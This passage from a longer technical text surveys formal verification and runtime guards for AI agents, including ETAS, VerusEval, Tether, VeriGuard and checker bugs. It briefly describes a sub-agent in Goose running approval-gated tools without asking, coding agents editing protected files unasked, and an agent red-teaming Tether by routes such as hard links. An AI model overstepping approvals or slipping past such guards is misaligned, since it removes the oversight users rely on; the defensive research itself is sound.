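An order rule also has to cover code that a script calls indirectly. In a bug report about the coding agent Goose, a user had required approval for sensitive tools, but a second agent started by the first ran such tools without asking. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, address this with a programming language in which order rules are part of a function's interface. Their main example is an agent that may change a code repository only after asking a person:

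```
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply;
```

For each function, the compiler works out a summary of the sequences of requests it can make, including those made by functions and agents it calls. The summary uses the notation of regular expressions. Version D would have the summary (`approve` `refund`)*, where the star means "repeated any number of times". The compiler turns the rule into an automaton and works out which states the summary can lead to. There are three possible outcomes:

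- If no sequence leads to the error state, the compiler has proved the rule.
- If every sequence leads there, the compiler rejects the program.
- If only some do, the program may run, but with a monitor that stops it before it breaks the rule.

Under these rules, the script that tests `order.damaged` twice would run with a monitor that never has to intervene, which avoids a false alarm. But a script that does refund before approving on one of its branches would also start, and the monitor might stop it halfway. If the shop wants a guarantee before the run, it has to treat the third outcome as a rejection.

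ETAS also applies its rules to rehearsals, where a developer might replace `Repo.apply` with a dummy that changes nothing. Many languages with effect types would then drop the call from the function's type, since it no longer has an outside effect. ETAS keeps the call in the summary, so a rehearsal that calls `Repo.apply` before asking still breaks the rule.

Tan and colleagues prove that no run can make a sequence of requests that the rule forbids, provided every outside action goes through the system. In a small set of tests, the compiler accepted two valid programs and rejected four faulty ones, including one that omitted the approval and one that asked for it too late. In all ten scenarios with part of a coding agent written in ETAS, the agent finished or refused as expected. These tests suggest that the compiler applies its rules correctly, but they don't show how often ordinary programs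 would need a monitor.

The rule itself is also weaker than the shop's policy. It requires a program to request approval but not to receive it, so a program could ask, be refused and write anyway without breaking the rule. After one request, the rule allows any number of writes, even if they make different changes. In the example, the program tests the answer with an ordinary `if`, and the system that carries out the write has to check at run time that the person agreed to that particular change.

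## Wrong policies, faulty checkers and checks left to run time

ETAS can prove that a program asks for approval, but the shop wants the approval to be granted as well. Any proof applies to the policy as written, and it assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate and the checker works.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for places where such assumptions fail. They spent more than eight months studying three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools, and two in the specifications.

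### Words without a formal meaning

The $500 limit is easy to formalise because it is about a sum of money. To formalise the mail policy, someone must also decide which addresses count as outside the company. A policy such as "do not share sensitive data" has no formal meaning until someone decides which data is sensitive.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats this as a central obstacle to controlling AI agents. A phone app has a fixed job, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance, but an agent gets a new task with every request, and its rules are usually written in ordinary language. The paper rejects letting the model interpret those rules itself, because an attacker may be able to manipulate it. It proposes translating the rules into a formal policy that a simple, predictable program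 enforces.

The translation would be correct if *N* and *P* agreed on whether to allow each action in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this directly, because *N* is ambiguous, so any automatic comparison will sometimes be wrong. According to the paper, existing systems typically have a language model do the translation and don't validate the result. It lists three open problems:

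- Grounding: fixing what the words in *N* refer to, such as which websites count as trusted.
- Checkability: restricting *N* and *P* to forms that a program can compare reliably.
- Synthesis: building a translator with a known limit on how far *P* can depart from *N*.

The argument is convincing for words like "sensitive" and "harmful". The shop can avoid much of the difficulty by writing its policies in terms its tools already use, such as orders, amounts and addresses.

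Even a precise specification can leave out a requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's contract required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], [9] would satisfy the contract.

Wang and colleagues evaluated 13,716 Rust files, each with a contract and a proof, that models had written for 762 tasks. Of the files the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. The checks looked for contracts that no program could break, tried sample inputs and outputs, and compared each contract with a reference. A correct contract can still get a warning, because the comparison may fail to find a proof or the reference may be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious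 references and judged that 36 probably had defects.

### Checking the policy itself

One remedy is to have the user confirm a readable version of the policy, as Astrogator does for Ansible programs. Councilman and colleagues describe the user's intention as a set of acceptable programs. The formal request also defines a set, which should contain all of these programs but usually contains others too. For instance, a request to create a file may not specify the file's owner. Confirmation works well for catching incorrect details in the request, but users can easily overlook missing ones.

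Confirming a policy is also of little use if it can change afterwards. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a person reviews a contract together with pseudocode and a record of how the model interpreted the task. The system then locks the contract, as Philipp's SPARK project did, and tests it on random inputs before anyone attempts a proof.

A long policy may be too complicated to check by reading. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy of 24 rules, plus lists of exceptions, for coding agents' shell commands. It also lists seven simpler statements that the policy should guarantee, such as "data labelled Secret never leaves the local network", and proves all seven in Lean.

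The proofs cover action sequences of any length. Write *S*₀ for the security state at the start, which includes the label of every file, and exec(*S*₀, *a*) for the state after a sequence *a* of actions under the policy. For a condition "bad" that the user wants to exclude, the theorem is:

for every sequence *a*, bad(exec(*S*₀, *a*)) is false.

The proof treats the guarantee like a loop invariant, with each permitted action as one pass through the loop. A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it. If the guarantee is false, the model looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean confirms the counterexample. If the shop's refund rules grew to include exceptions for loyal customers, lost parcels and so on, the shop could use the same method to prove that no combination of exceptions lets the total exceed $500.

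Tether still needs someone to decide what "Secret" means. Its policy matches file names against patterns such as `.aws/credentials`. If someone pastes a password into `notes.txt`, Tether will treat the file as public unless the user has labelled it.

### When a tool behaves differently

The proof for version A holds only if `refund` pays exactly the amount requested. Suppose the payment service sometimes pays but fails to confirm, and `refund` retries. The customer with order 17 may then get $200 twice, bringing the total to 200 + 200 + 150 = $550, which is over the limit.

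Fonseca and colleagues found a similar bug in a system called Chapar. Its servers accepted duplicate network packets and applied the same update again, which could overwrite newer data. In another system, Verdi, the server treated the result of each network read as a complete request and crashed when it received only part of one.

The shop could write a more cautious postcondition, which assumes that a refund may cost up to twice its amount. Version A would then fail the check, because 2 × $350 is $700. The shop could instead number each refund so that the payment service ignores repeats, and then test whether the service does ignore them. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

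A proof can also fail because something changes between a check and the action that depends on it. Suppose `approve("order-17")` checks that the customer has returned the goods. Before `refund` runs, a colleague using another program records that the parcel was empty. Version A still calls the two tools in the right order, but it pays out on an approval that is no longer justified. The script can change too. If the checker and the interpreter each read it from a shared folder, someone could change 200 to 2000 between the two reads, so the shop should run the exact copy it checked.

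Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies it in agents that use web browsers, where a page may change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a language model identifies risky pairs of tool calls, and an automaton halts the second call or replaces both with a single tool, such as `approve_and_refund`. Together with rewritten prompts, these measures reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks, according to Rashidi. A combined tool prevents the flaw only if nobody can change the order being refunded while the tool runs.

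### Trusting the checker

The trusted base is everything whose failure could make the guarantee false. When a checker translates a script into formulas for an SMT solver, the trusted base includes the policy, the tool descriptions, the translator, the solver and the interpreter that later runs the script.

A small proof checker, such as the kernel of Lean, can replace the solver in this list, as in proof-carrying code. Another option is to verify the analyser itself by proving once that its rules are sound, as Agni does for some of the eBPF verifier's rules. Users must then trust that proof and its description of the programming language, but not the analyser's code.

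Evidence on how often checkers fail is mixed. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) compared the verdicts of Boogie, which Dafny relies on, with the results of executing nearly a million programs. Boogie accepted none of the incorrect programs but rejected about 20% of the correct ones. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that testing with random programs led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, and exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that chip designers use to approve their work. The paper's author isn't fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice. That may be right for honest mistakes, but an attacker who writes scripts can search for a bug and exploit it.

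Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed how an apparently checked proof can be worthless. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. When that part started at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The `native_decide` command lets a proof use results from compiled code, so a proof could use this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

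`native_decide` had added the compiler to the trusted base, so the kernel was not at fault. A careful reader could have noticed this addition in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions. Lean's advice to recipients of proofs from a possibly malicious source is to write the theorem statement independently, build the proof in a sandbox and check the result again outside it, if possible with a separately written checker. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes such a check for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which an independent kernel called nanoda went through 1,484,729 declarations and found no type error.

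Running a verified program adds still more to the trusted base. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tested a file-compression program that other agents had written and verified in Lean. In 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code, but a 156-byte file could trigger one in Lean's runtime system, which every compiled Lean program uses. Lean (2026) fixed the runtime error in April. The agent also found a way to crash the program's archive reader, which had no specification.

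### Leaving some checks to run time

A static proof can make a runtime check unnecessary. Once the checker has proved that version C pays at most $400, `refund` doesn't have to compare each payment with the limit. If the checker can't prove this for a script, the shop can keep the comparison and run the script anyway. Skipping the comparison saves negligible time when processing a refund, unlike when processing a packet in the Linux kernel, but the proof also shows that the check would never stop the script halfway.

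For version D, the shop can put the limit in a wrapper around the payment tool:

```
class Budget:
    def __init__(self, limit):
        self.left = limit

    def refund(self, order, amount):
        if amount < 0 or amount > self.left:
            raise BudgetExceeded()
        self.left = self.left - amount     # reserve the money first
        pay_out(order, amount)
```

The shop creates `Budget(500)` and gives the script only its `refund` function. The money paid plus the money left never exceeds $500, whatever the loop does, even if someone deletes the test in version D or replaces the loop with `while True`. The wrapper must check for negative amounts, because a "refund" of −$1,000 would otherwise raise the remaining budget to $1,500. It reserves the money before paying it, so a failed payment can waste some of the budget but can't push spending over the limit.

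The guarantee holds only if the script has no other way to call `pay_out` or change `left`, so in Python the budget should run in a separate process. The budget must also handle one call at a time, and `pay_out` must pay exactly the amount requested. An endless series of $0 refunds would still pass every check, so the shop also needs a limit on steps, similar to Ethereum's gas.

Suppose version D no longer has its own test, and complaints arrive for $200, $150, $180 and $40. The script pays the first two, which total $350. The third would bring the total to $530, so the wrapper raises an error and the script stops. The third order has an approval but no refund. The fourth customer gets nothing, although $40 was still within the budget. If someone restarts the script with a new budget, it may pay the first two customers again. The shop would then have paid $700, even though each run stayed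 within the limit.

The wrapper could instead refuse the third refund and let the script continue. The fourth customer would then get the $40. But if the script ignores the refusal, it might tell the third customer that the money is on its way.

With its test in place, version D never triggers the error. In every round, `total` plus `left` is 500, so an amount that passes the script's test also fits the remaining budget. This proof shows that the wrapper won't interrupt the job, and if the proof is wrong, the wrapper still protects the money.

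### VeriGuard

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies static verification to the runtime check rather than to the agent's script. A user describes a rule in ordinary language, and a language model writes a Python function that allows or refuses an action, along with preconditions and postconditions for the function.

The system then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation. Next it generates tests and revises the function until it passes. Finally, a Python verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its conditions, and any error goes back to the model for another revision. The finished function checks each of the agent's actions before it happens.

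Miculicich and colleagues tested several responses to a violation on a set of attacks against agents. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Halt only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
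| Halt the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Without attacks, the agent completed 61.7% of its tasks, so the last method did not measurably reduce task completion. With three other models, VeriGuard also stopped every attack, but the agents' task completion rates were 9 to 15 percentage points lower than without attacks.

The results give little evidence about whether the proof helped, because successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added formal verification. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether each action broke the rules, also stopped every attack, but the Gemini agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. VeriGuard's higher completion rate may be partly due to how it responded to violations, since it did about as well as the simpler defence when it only blocked actions.

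The proof also covers only the function, not the information it receives. At run time, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. In an example from the system's instructions, a message is meant for `alex@example.com` and a person mentioned only by name. The sample answer gives that person the address `dona@example.com`, which appears nowhere in the message. A verified function could approve that address while the agent sends the message to a different one. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user must also check the generated conditions by hand.

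### Tether

Tether runs a command in a disposable layer over the file system instead of asking a model what the command will do. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and infers abstract actions from them, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Labels stay with data as it moves between files. In one example, Tether allows an agent to upload a harmless report to a website. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and repeats the same upload command. Tether blocks it this time, because the report now has the inventory's label. It would also block the upload if the inventory had passed through ten temporary files first.

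If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether keeps the changes to the files. Otherwise it discards them, so a refused command leaves no half-edited files behind. Tether holds each request to the internet until it has checked the actions so far, but it can't take back a request it has already released.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, it opened secret files, for example with a search command that reads every file it reaches. Tether treats anything a program reads as a possible influence on what it writes later.

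For comparison, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. Adding Tether's policy to the model's instructions lowered the false-alarm rate to 3.5%, but also lowered the share of harmful runs caught to 89.2%.

These figures are somewhat favourable to Tether. They exclude runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can't yet track in detail, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks. Because the runs were recordings, the experiment couldn't measure how many tasks an agent would complete under Tether. Tracing system calls slowed the experiments, but the researchers don't say by how much.

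They also had an agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether. Early versions missed some ways of moving data, such as hard links, which give the same file a second name. The Lean proofs couldn't reveal these gaps because they assume that the list of actions Tether infers is complete.
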